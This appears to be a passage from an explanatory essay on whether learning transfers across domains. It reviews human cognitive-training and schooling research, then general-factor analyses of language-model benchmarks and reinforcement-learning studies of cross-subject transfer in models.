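Some of this disagreement comes from what people mean by "far". Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) lists nine dimensions on which training and test can differ. Three concern what people transfer, and six concern the circumstances. The table applies them to the fortress experiment without a hint and to the telephone survey.

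| Dimension | Fortress story | Statistics course |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | One solution, which illustrates a principle | General principles |
| Performance change | Finding the solution | Giving a statistical explanation |
| Memory demands | Recalling the story and seeing that it applies | Recalling a principle and seeing that it applies |
| Knowledge domain | Warfare to medicine | Statistics to sport |
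| Physical context | Same session | Classroom to home |
| Temporal context | Minutes | Days to months |
| Functional context | Memory test to puzzle | University course to opinion survey |
| Social context | Working alone both times | Class to telephone conversation |
| Modality | Written both times | Mostly written work to speech |

Each study tests far transfer in some respects and near transfer in others. People who read the fortress story had to apply it to a very different subject, but only a few minutes later and in the same setting. The statistics students had to use their training in a different place, for a different purpose, and sometimes long after learning it, but they had spent a term on the principles. Barnett and Ceci conclude that it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They see substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but say nobody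 has tested many of the most important conditions.

### Training a general capacity

Nearly two decades later, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues nonetheless arrived at a single estimate of zero for far transfer in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. Their second-order meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, covered 1,555 measured effects and 21,968 participants.

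Much of this research concerns working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Training programmes exercise it with memory tasks that may get harder as people improve. Many other activities rely on working memory, so the programmes' designers hope that increasing it will also improve reasoning and schoolwork. Other studies have used chess, music lessons or video games for the same purpose.

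Sala and colleagues express each effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 means that the trained group improved by 0.12 standard deviations more than the control group, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 55th percentile. Working-memory training had an average effect of 0.30 on other memory tasks, which is near transfer. The effects on less similar abilities, such as reasoning and language, were smaller:

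| Training | All control groups | Active control groups | Active control groups, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Average over all ten kinds of training and population | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

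An active control group does some other demanding activity during the training period, while a passive one usually waits for the second test. People who expect a programme to make them cleverer may try harder on that test, and an active control group should share some of this expectation. Publication bias arises because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When the results are adjusted for both the type of control group and publication bias, far transfer disappears and the near-transfer effect of working-memory training falls to 0.19.

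Working memory and reasoning ability are strongly correlated, but training working memory does little or nothing to improve reasoning. Sala and colleagues argue that if the training had increased people's working-memory capacity, their reasoning should have improved too. They think people probably just became more skilled at a certain type of memory task.

The estimate of zero is less precise than it looks. Only three of the chess studies had active control groups. Where the statistical test found no good evidence of a positive effect, Sala and colleagues usually chose whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. This choice could hide a very small benefit but not a large one, since the average effect with active control groups was only 0.04 before any correction.

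Researchers also disagree about why effects shrink when studies use active control groups. In *Quantifying the Difference between Active and Passive Control Groups in Cognitive Interventions*, Au, Gibson and colleagues (2020) combined 34 meta-analyses and separately examined 42 studies that included both active and passive control groups. Neither analysis showed a meaningful difference in how well the two kinds of control group performed. They note that working memory studies with active control groups report smaller effects because their trained groups improve less, and nobody knows why. This weakens the argument that earlier successes were placebo effects, but the average effect is still small.

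The meta-analysis covers only a few of the combinations that Barnett and Ceci describe. Its participants practised tasks or games for a limited period and took cognitive tests straight afterwards. Its results are strong evidence that such practice does not strengthen reasoning in general. They have much less bearing on Nisbett's experiments, in which people learned an explicit rule and then applied it to new material.

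### What a year of school does

School lasts far longer than any training programme. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob published a meta-analysis of 42 data sets, with more than 600,000 participants, to estimate how much an extra year of education raises intelligence test scores. Children who score well also tend to stay at school longer, so they used only studies that had some way of separating cause from effect.

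Some of these studies adjusted for people's earlier test scores and found a gain of about one IQ point per year of schooling. Studies of reforms that forced pupils to stay at school longer found about two points. A third group compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of schooling, and found about five points. This third group tested children who were still at school, so part of the larger gain may fade later.

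One IQ point is a fifteenth of a standard deviation, so these effects range from less than a tenth to about a third of a standard deviation per year. Sala and colleagues regard the effect of schooling on general ability as modest. They argue that if years of demanding schoolwork do so little, a few weeks of training are unlikely to do more.

A higher IQ score doesn't necessarily mean greater general ability, though. Many intelligence tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach directly. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined this with data on 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took further tests at about 70. If schooling had raised Spearman's general factor, the shared component of people's scores on different tests, it should have raised scores most on the tests that reflect this factor most strongly. A model in which schooling improved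 particular skills directly fitted the data better. The study covered one generation in one country, and its members weren't randomly assigned to more or less schooling.

Admission lotteries come closer to a true experiment. In 2014 Amy Finn and colleagues studied pupils in Massachusetts, where some popular schools admit pupils by lottery. Pupils who won places did better on the state mathematics test than those who lost, but not on tests of working memory, mental speed or reasoning with unfamiliar patterns. This shows that a school can raise achievement in mathematics without a measurable gain in more general reasoning. It doesn't show the effect of an extra year of school, because both groups had attended for the same number of years.

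## Are models that do well on one kind of task good at the rest?

Training people's working memory does little to improve their reasoning, yet people with good working memories also tend to reason well. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one test tended to do well on others, even when the tests were as different as classics and telling musical pitches apart. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained these correlations. Language models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, and the correlations are often stronger than in people.

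### From a table of correlations to a general factor

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if they show no such trend. A correlation matrix gives the coefficient for every pair of tests. This one is invented:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
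| Mathematics | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Programming | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Law | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Principal component analysis shows how much of the variation in such scores a single number per model could capture. The analyst first rescales each test so that its scores have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, which gives these three tests a total variance of 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Every pair of tests has the same correlation here, so each test gets the same weight, 1/√3, and the variance of the sum is a third of the total of all nine entries in the matrix: (3 + 6 × 0.6) / 3 = 2.2. The first component therefore captures 2.2 / 3, or 73%, of the total variance.

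If n tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. With r fixed at 0.5, the share falls from 63% for four tests to 55% for ten and 51% for forty, so a high share from a few tests is less impressive than it looks. Factor analysis, a related method, assumes that each test also has some error of its own, and looks for hidden factors behind the variation that the tests share.

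People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*).

### One dimension in many benchmarks

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models, using public results on 12 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The tests covered subjects such as school arithmetic, common sense and academic knowledge. Many of the 3,862 models in the results were slight variations on one another, so the researchers cut the sample to 591 to avoid counting the same evidence many times. Scores on the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Two larger samples, from which they had removed fewer near-duplicates, gave very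 similar results.

A later study by Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in creative work, with one factor accounting for 81.5% of the variance among 83 models scored in six domains. That factor persisted after a statistical adjustment for the models' ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and removing the story-writing domain barely changed its share of the variance.

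Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared benchmarks by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the models. It grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on a coding test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

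*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to measure. If a mathematics test correlated about as strongly with a history quiz as with other mathematics tests, the scores would be little evidence that models have a distinct mathematical ability. They might simply reflect how good a model is at benchmarks.

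Epoch AI treats the agreement between tests as a reason to combine them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index merges 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on several of them, and models that do well on the harder ones score higher. This lets readers compare an old model with a new one even if the two have no test in common.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind an earlier version of the index. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. Most models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. This could make the scores look more one-dimensional than they are.

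The second component was much smaller, and barely larger than one would expect from random data. High scores went to models that were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, but relatively weak at understanding video and solving the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

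### Does the general factor split?

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and analysed four benchmarks separately in each period: MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (the programming problems from the Codex study).

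| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which write long chains of steps before answering. Krakauer suggests that these models pulled ahead in competition mathematics and difficult science, while others continued to rely on what they had learned in training. If so, a single number would describe a model's abilities less well than before.

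Four models are far too few to establish this. To check the earlier periods, Krakauer randomly shuffled each test's scores among the models, which removes any real relationship between tests. With seven models, the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance in about one shuffle in twenty. A 64% share could easily arise by chance in the period with only four models, and he acknowledges that no significance test is possible there.

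The drop from 92% to 80% rests on slightly more data, but something other than specialisation could explain it. Krakauer notes that a benchmark stops being informative once the leading models approach full marks. If nearly every model scores over 90% in school arithmetic, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other tasks. The average correlation would then fall even if the models' abilities were as closely related as before.

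Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after removing the first component from five benchmarks, the previous four plus GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated positively, at 0.59, as did school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53. Seven of the ten pairs correlated negatively, which he interprets as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another.

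But removing the first component forces some correlations to be negative. When five tests have nearly equal weights in that component, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to almost zero, so a model with a positive remainder on one test must have a negative one on another. If the remainders have similar variances across tests, their average correlation must be close to −1/4, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two pairs of tests that still correlate positively are therefore better evidence of specialisation than the negatively correlated pairs, though his significance test does not support a second component.

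Other analyses find more than one dimension. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 34 tasks in 2023 and settled on three factors, which they labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The comprehension factor was moderately correlated with the other two, and the three-factor model fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards.

A 2026 extension of Epoch's index has four dimensions, roughly abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. It also includes human scores, which are hard to fit on a single scale because most people do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. The four-dimensional version predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than the original single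 scale did. However, only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated runs also produced different dimensions until the researchers added assumptions, such as that human experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. The evidence for more than one dimension is therefore better than the evidence for these particular four.

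### Newer, larger and trained on everything

A strong general factor supports the correlation claim but not the transfer claim, because models also differ in age, size and training.

Release date is the most obvious problem. In this invented example, the better mathematician of each year is the worse lawyer:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2022 | 30 | 20 |
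| C | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2025 | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between the two scores is about 0.95 across all four models, but −1 within each year. The overall correlation is high only because both scores improved between 2022 and 2025.

In an example from Epoch AI, METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any other benchmark will rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other tests.

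To separate the effect of date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. For the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. So a model that was unusually good for its date in one subject tended to be unusually good in others too. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation, although a straight line may not remove all of the effect of time.

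But models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size. A company may release a flagship model and a smaller version on the same day, and the flagship will usually do better on every task. Kearns examined size directly, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters in each model. By the formula above, these correlations would give first components that explain about 66% and 51% of the variance.

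Something other than size must explain the rest, and it helps predict scores. Kearns estimated each model's abilities from 18 of the tasks, used the weaker models to determine how those abilities related to the remaining task, and predicted how the strongest fifth of models would score on that task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone.

Kearns also argues that the dominant factor found in other studies is largely a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance. When the analysis included model size and rescaled the scores to allow for S-shaped growth, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Rescaling alone was therefore enough to break up the dominant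 factor, which weakens the case that size had created it.

Developers spend their budgets on training as well as size, so two models of equal size can differ in how much text they learned from and how much further training followed. Neither Krakauer's adjustment for date nor Kearns's adjustment for size removes these differences.

Developers also decide which subjects to train on, so scores on different tasks can rise together without any transfer. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability, so improvement on one task transfers to the others. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes completely separate work to improve, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many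 things.

Epoch regards the Claude-like second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other long practical tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. However, the component was barely distinguishable from noise, and a company's priorities are not a controlled experiment. The coding work might also have improved the models' mathematics, but by less than direct training did at other companies.

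Finally, models share much of their training data, because most developers collect text from the internet. If that text explains both contracts and calculus well, models that learn more from it will improve at both. Developers also aim their training at known benchmarks, as Sutskever suggested and Krakauer points out, whereas people taking an intelligence test have not usually spent years preparing for it.

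### A general factor without a general ability

Even if models differed in none of these ways, a general factor would not prove that a single general ability exists. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, made this argument against Spearman in 1916 and developed it for decades. Tredoux (2025) sets out the mature version, in which the mind contains many small, independent abilities that Thomson called bonds. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those bonds.

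Suppose there are 1,000 abilities, each varying from person to person with a variance of 1, and each test draws on a random half. A test's scores then have a variance of 500. Any two tests have about 250 abilities in common, and only these make their scores move together, so the correlation is about 250 / 500 = 0.5. More generally, if two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of N abilities, the expected correlation is

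p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

Being strong in one of the 1,000 abilities doesn't make anyone more likely to be strong in another. Yet if ten tests each draw on half of the abilities, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55% of the variance, and the other nine account for about 5% each. An analyst who didn't know how the scores arose would see one strong dimension and a lot of noise, much as in real data.

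Spearman had a stricter check for a general factor. If one factor explains all the correlations among four tests, then r₁₃ × r₂₄ should equal r₁₄ × r₂₃, where r₁₃ is the correlation between the first and third tests, and so on. Thomson's model also satisfies this equation, because both products equal √(p₁p₂p₃p₄). *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) concludes that correlations alone cannot distinguish Spearman's account from Thomson's. *Measuring mental capacity* also finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

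Tredoux objects that if every bond can contribute to any test, each one is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has merely cut Spearman's g into parts. This is a fair reply to Thomson's claim that chance alone produces the pattern, because a thousand abilities that each helped with only one subject would not produce it.

For training, however, it matters a great deal whether general ability is a single ability or many. Suppose a mathematics test and a law test each draw on 500 abilities and share 250. If a mathematics course strengthens all 500 mathematical abilities equally, the law score will rise by half as much as the mathematics score. If the course strengthens only the 250 that law doesn't use, the law score won't change. The correlation before the course was 0.5 in both cases, so no one could have used it to predict which would happen. This reasoning is close to Thorndike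 and Woodworth's theory of identical elements.

*A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) proposes another explanation, in which separate abilities help one another develop. For example, better reading might help a child learn arithmetic, and arithmetic might help with science. Scores on all the tests would then be positively correlated without any single ability behind them. Transfer would cause these correlations, so evidence against a general ability would not rule out transfer.

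### Which correlations would count for more?

Correlations between scores on different tasks would be more informative if the models were similar in release date, size and amount of training. If the models that did unexpectedly well in mathematics also did unexpectedly well in law and planning, a shared ability would then be a more plausible explanation, because the pattern could not simply be due to some models being newer or larger. Comparing models trained on the same text would also help, since one developer's training data might be better on every subject.

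Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not seen in training, and checking whether the results correlate with the general dimension. A correlation on a familiar kind of exam might mean only that developers prepared their models for that exam as well as for the other benchmarks. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data. Epoch also suspects a selection effect, because a benchmark attracts more attention when the best models do badly on it.

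Haznitrama and colleagues gave models visual puzzles that require working out the missing figure in a three-by-three grid. Scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence that visual reasoning is a separate ability, because the study tested only ten models and the correlation with ARC-AGI-2 is based on six. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7.

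A larger study with closely matched models could settle whether scores on abstract visual reasoning correlate with scores on the other tasks. Researchers would also have to train a model on one subject and test it on the others to learn whether the scores reflect a single ability, as Spearman proposed, or many, as Thomson did, and to predict which scores would rise after training in mathematics.

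## Does training a model on one subject improve its reasoning in others?

Several groups of researchers have trained language models on one subject at a time and tested them on others. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), whose gains may transfer differently from those of supervised fine-tuning. The researchers agree that transfer is uneven, but they disagree about which subjects are worth training on, most of all about mathematics.

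### Eighteen models, before and after

For their first study, Hu and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and chose 18 whose developers had used reinforcement learning and disclosed the training data. Fourteen of these had trained on mathematics, programming or both. The researchers then gave each model and its base model the same 16 tests. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

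The individual results behind these averages varied widely. Eight of the 18 models got worse in the subject they were trained on, and six improved outside it. Two versions of a programming model called Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 30 and 25 points in programming, and without them the average change in the trained subject would be −0.2. One of the two solved 0.5% of the problems in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, before this training and 76.8% afterwards. Its base model probably could already write such programs but rarely put them in a format the test could process.

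The averages also weight each test by its number of questions. The same Absolute Zero model's average outside programming fell by 23 points, even though the model improved on six of the nine non-programming tests. Its score in school arithmetic rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. The overall loss comes mainly from LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks, where the model's score fell from 61.7% to 17.5%.

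Hu and colleagues also grouped the models by training subject. Those trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 in knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Models trained on knowledge-heavy material gained 21.40 points in mathematics.

That last figure is weak evidence of transfer. One model in the group, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, went from 46.4% to 95.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Hu and colleagues list it as trained to follow instructions, but its developer, Nvidia, had also trained it on mathematics. The two models trained on finance mostly got worse at mathematics, and one fell from 67.5% to 22.1% on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition.

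### One model trained three ways

The second study avoids this problem because it trained three copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model and varied only the subject. The table shows the base model's scores and how many percentage points each copy gained or lost. The averages give every test equal weight.

| Test | Base model (%) | Trained on mathematics | Trained on programming | Trained on knowledge |
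|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.7 | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | +2.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | +4.0 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 68.3 | +0.5 | −1.7 | +0.5 |
| Average, mathematics | 63.8 | +2.9 | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | +2.8 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| Codeforces | 2.4 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Polyglot | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 |
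| BigCodeBench | 11.2 | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 |
| MBPP | 47.4 | +4.0 | +6.6 | +1.9 |
| USACO | 5.2 | +0.3 | −5.2 | −1.6 |
| Average, programming | 21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| TabFact (checking facts against tables) | 66.8 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |
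| Average, knowledge | 53.0 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Training on mathematics improved scores on all four mathematics tests and six of the seven programming tests. The average programming score was higher after training on mathematics than after training on programming. The copy of the model trained on programming more than doubled its score on BigCodeBench but did much worse on HumanEval, and its average mathematics score fell.

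The knowledge copy did worse on four of the five knowledge tests. It did learn from its own training problems, on which its average reward rose by 71%, compared with 21.7% for programming and 9.7% for mathematics. Hu and colleagues think that knowledge-heavy tasks vary too much to share a method. If so, a finance test is only loosely "in-domain" for a model that practised on general questions from many subjects.

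Many of these differences are small enough to be luck. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so two equally good models could easily differ by five points. Hu and colleagues also trained only one model per subject, so their significance tests account for the number of questions but not for variation between training runs on the same data.

This result also depends on how the tests are weighted. Hu and colleagues report that the copy trained on mathematics lost 1.81 points outside mathematics, but it gained about 0.5 points if every test counts equally. Most of the reported loss must come from FinBench, the only test on which its score fell sharply. There is therefore better evidence that training on mathematics helped this model with programming than that it harmed its reasoning in general.

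Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere. They emphasise that the gap between the two figures is about five points for both base models, and conclude that poor generalisation is inherent to this kind of training. But transfer differed despite the similar gap. By their measure, it was negative for the first model and positive for the second.

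They also tested the first model at intervals during a longer training run on mathematics. Between 100 and 1,200 steps, its gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points, while the drop in its scores outside mathematics grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points.

### Do similar steps explain the pattern?

Hu and colleagues argue that transfer depends on whether two subjects involve similar reasoning. To measure this similarity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 problems from the tests. GPT-4o then labeled each step as one of eight kinds, such as planning, carrying out an operation or checking. Each subject's profile was the share of steps of each kind.

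They compared the profiles using the Jeffreys divergence. If pᵢ is the share of steps of kind i in one subject and qᵢ is the share in the other, the divergence is

J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the profiles are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose there were only two kinds of step, and one subject used them equally while the other used one 75% of the time and the other 25%. The divergence would be 0.25 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 2, or about 0.27. The measured values were 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-heavy subjects, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge-heavy subjects.

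This ordering fits the gain from mathematics to programming, but not much of the other evidence. The divergence between two subjects is the same in both directions, but transfer often depends on which subject the model is trained on. Training on mathematics improved programming, but training on programming did not improve mathematics on average. Training on knowledge-heavy questions slightly improved mathematics, while training on mathematics lowered the average score on knowledge-heavy tests.

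The sizes of the divergences are also puzzling. Mathematics is much closer to the knowledge-heavy subjects than programming is, yet training on neither improved results in those subjects. Within each subject, Hu and colleagues found an average divergence of 0.19 between pairs of knowledge tests, 0.15 in mathematics and 0.14 in programming. Such a small difference is a poor explanation for why practice helped in mathematics and hurt in knowledge-heavy subjects.

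One reason may be that the labels describe the form of a step, not its content. Factorising an equation and applying a clause of a contract can both be labelled as carrying out an operation, the most common label in all three subjects. The solutions also came from Claude, a far more capable model than the one whose transfer Hu and colleagues wanted to explain.

They suggest that transfer runs in this direction because mathematics is more fundamental than programming, and because knowledge-heavy reasoning contains the essential parts of mathematical reasoning along with much else. The step profiles don't test either idea. If the second were right, we would also expect practice in mathematics to help at least a little with legal or medical problems, since it would improve part of the reasoning they require.

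### Logic, puzzles and tables

*When Domains Interact* used a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 5,000 problems from each of four subjects. The logic problems describe an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie, and the model has to work out who is who. The puzzles come in 36 other types. This transfer matrix gives the changes in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
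|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |
| Approximate starting score (%) | 40 | 10 | 21 | 2 |

Every number is positive, unlike in the results of Hu and colleagues. Training on the island problems, in which the model learned to identify liars, improved its mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The suggested explanation is that the model had seen so much mathematics in pretraining that almost any reinforcement learning brought out its mathematical ability. If so, the island problems made the model more reliable at something it could already do and taught it little or no mathematics.

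The gains in science need even more caution. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a readable answer. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6%, still worse than guessing, and may only have taught it to finish its answers properly. Only the copies trained on science or puzzles ended above 25%.

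In logic, the model reached 97.7% on the island problems after practising them, but no more than 33% after training on anything else.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six subjects, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 1,000 problems per subject. The subjects were mathematics, programming, logic, science, questions about data tables, and "simulation", which means predicting a program's output from its input, or the reverse, without running it. Training on tables raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for training on mathematics. Both tables and simulation require a model to look up values and keep track of them, which may be why training on tables helped with simulation.

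Across all the pairs of subjects tested, training on tables was among the best ways to improve reasoning in other subjects, and training on mathematics was among the worst. Developers who concentrate on mathematics because its answers are easy to check may therefore be choosing a subject that helps the others less than most would.

### Predicting transfer from gradients

Yang and colleagues wanted to predict which subjects would help each other without training a separate model for each. They used the gradient, which training already computes at every step. The gradient shows how quickly the model's error, or loss, would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

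A step that reduces the loss in one subject also changes the loss in others. If g_A and g_B are the gradients for subjects A and B, and η is the size of the step, then after a step on A

new loss on B ≈ old loss on B − η (g_A · g_B),

where the dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on A should help with B, and if it is negative, training on A should do harm.

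Suppose a model has only two parameters, and its gradient is (1, 0) for tables, (0.6, 0.8) for simulation and (−0.6, 0.8) for mathematics. A training step of size 0.1 on tables lowers the loss on simulation by about 0.06, because the dot product of the two gradients is 0.6. The same step raises the loss on mathematics by about 0.06, because the dot product of the tables and mathematics gradients is −0.6.

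Real gradients have billions of entries and vary from one batch of problems to the next. Yang and colleagues used only the last four layers of the model, compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers in a way that roughly preserves angles, and averaged over recent steps. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the gradients for each pair of subjects, which is their dot product after both are scaled to length 1. The cosine ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

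The cosines were small, mostly between −0.15 and 0.15, but they formed a consistent pattern. Tables aligned positively with simulation, science and logic. Mathematics and programming aligned negatively with nearly every other subject, and most negatively with each other, although Hu and colleagues had found that these two involve the most similar steps of any pair they compared. Training on two subjects can evidently change a model's parameters in different directions even when its solutions are organised in similar ways.

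Yang and colleagues used the cosines to decide which subject the model should practise next. Their method mainly favours subjects that align well with the rest, but it also considers how much the model can currently learn from each. The model learns most from problems that it solves on only some attempts. They tested the trained models on 14 benchmarks, with three training runs for each method. The table shows average accuracy.

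| How the next subject was chosen | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Llama3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| At random | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics first, then the rest | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| By how much the model can learn | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| By alignment and how much it can learn | 33.9 | 31.3 |

Using alignment to choose what to train on beat random choice by about two points. This gain is modest but larger than the usual variation between runs, so alignment is useful for making that choice. Starting with mathematics made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that mathematics is a foundation for other reasoning.

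Alignment is less convincing as a predictor of transfer between particular subjects. Yang and colleagues note that it matches their transfer matrix at the extremes, with tables near the top and mathematics at the bottom, but they don't report how well it predicts individual cells. Their method also trained the model less on mathematics and programming than random selection did, yet average scores on the tests of both still rose. They attribute this to a broader improvement in solving problems with checkable answers, which alignment doesn't capture.

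Like the divergence, the cosine is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why, in *When Domains Interact*, logic training added 24.2 points to the mathematics score while mathematics training added only 9.0 to the logic score. The formula is also accurate only for a small step, and the gradients change as training continues.

### Is mathematics a good subject to train on?

The three sets of experiments give different answers, but they also differ in almost every other respect. In the table, the amount of practice is the number of problems in each subject multiplied by the number of times the model trained on them.

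| Study | Parameters | MATH-500 before training | Amount of practice | Result of training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 84% | 40,000 × 1 | Helps programming, but not knowledge-heavy subjects |
| *When Domains Interact* | 4 billion | About 40% | 5,000 × 15 | Helps science and logic somewhat, puzzles slightly |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 53% | 1,000 × 2 | Among the weakest of six sources |

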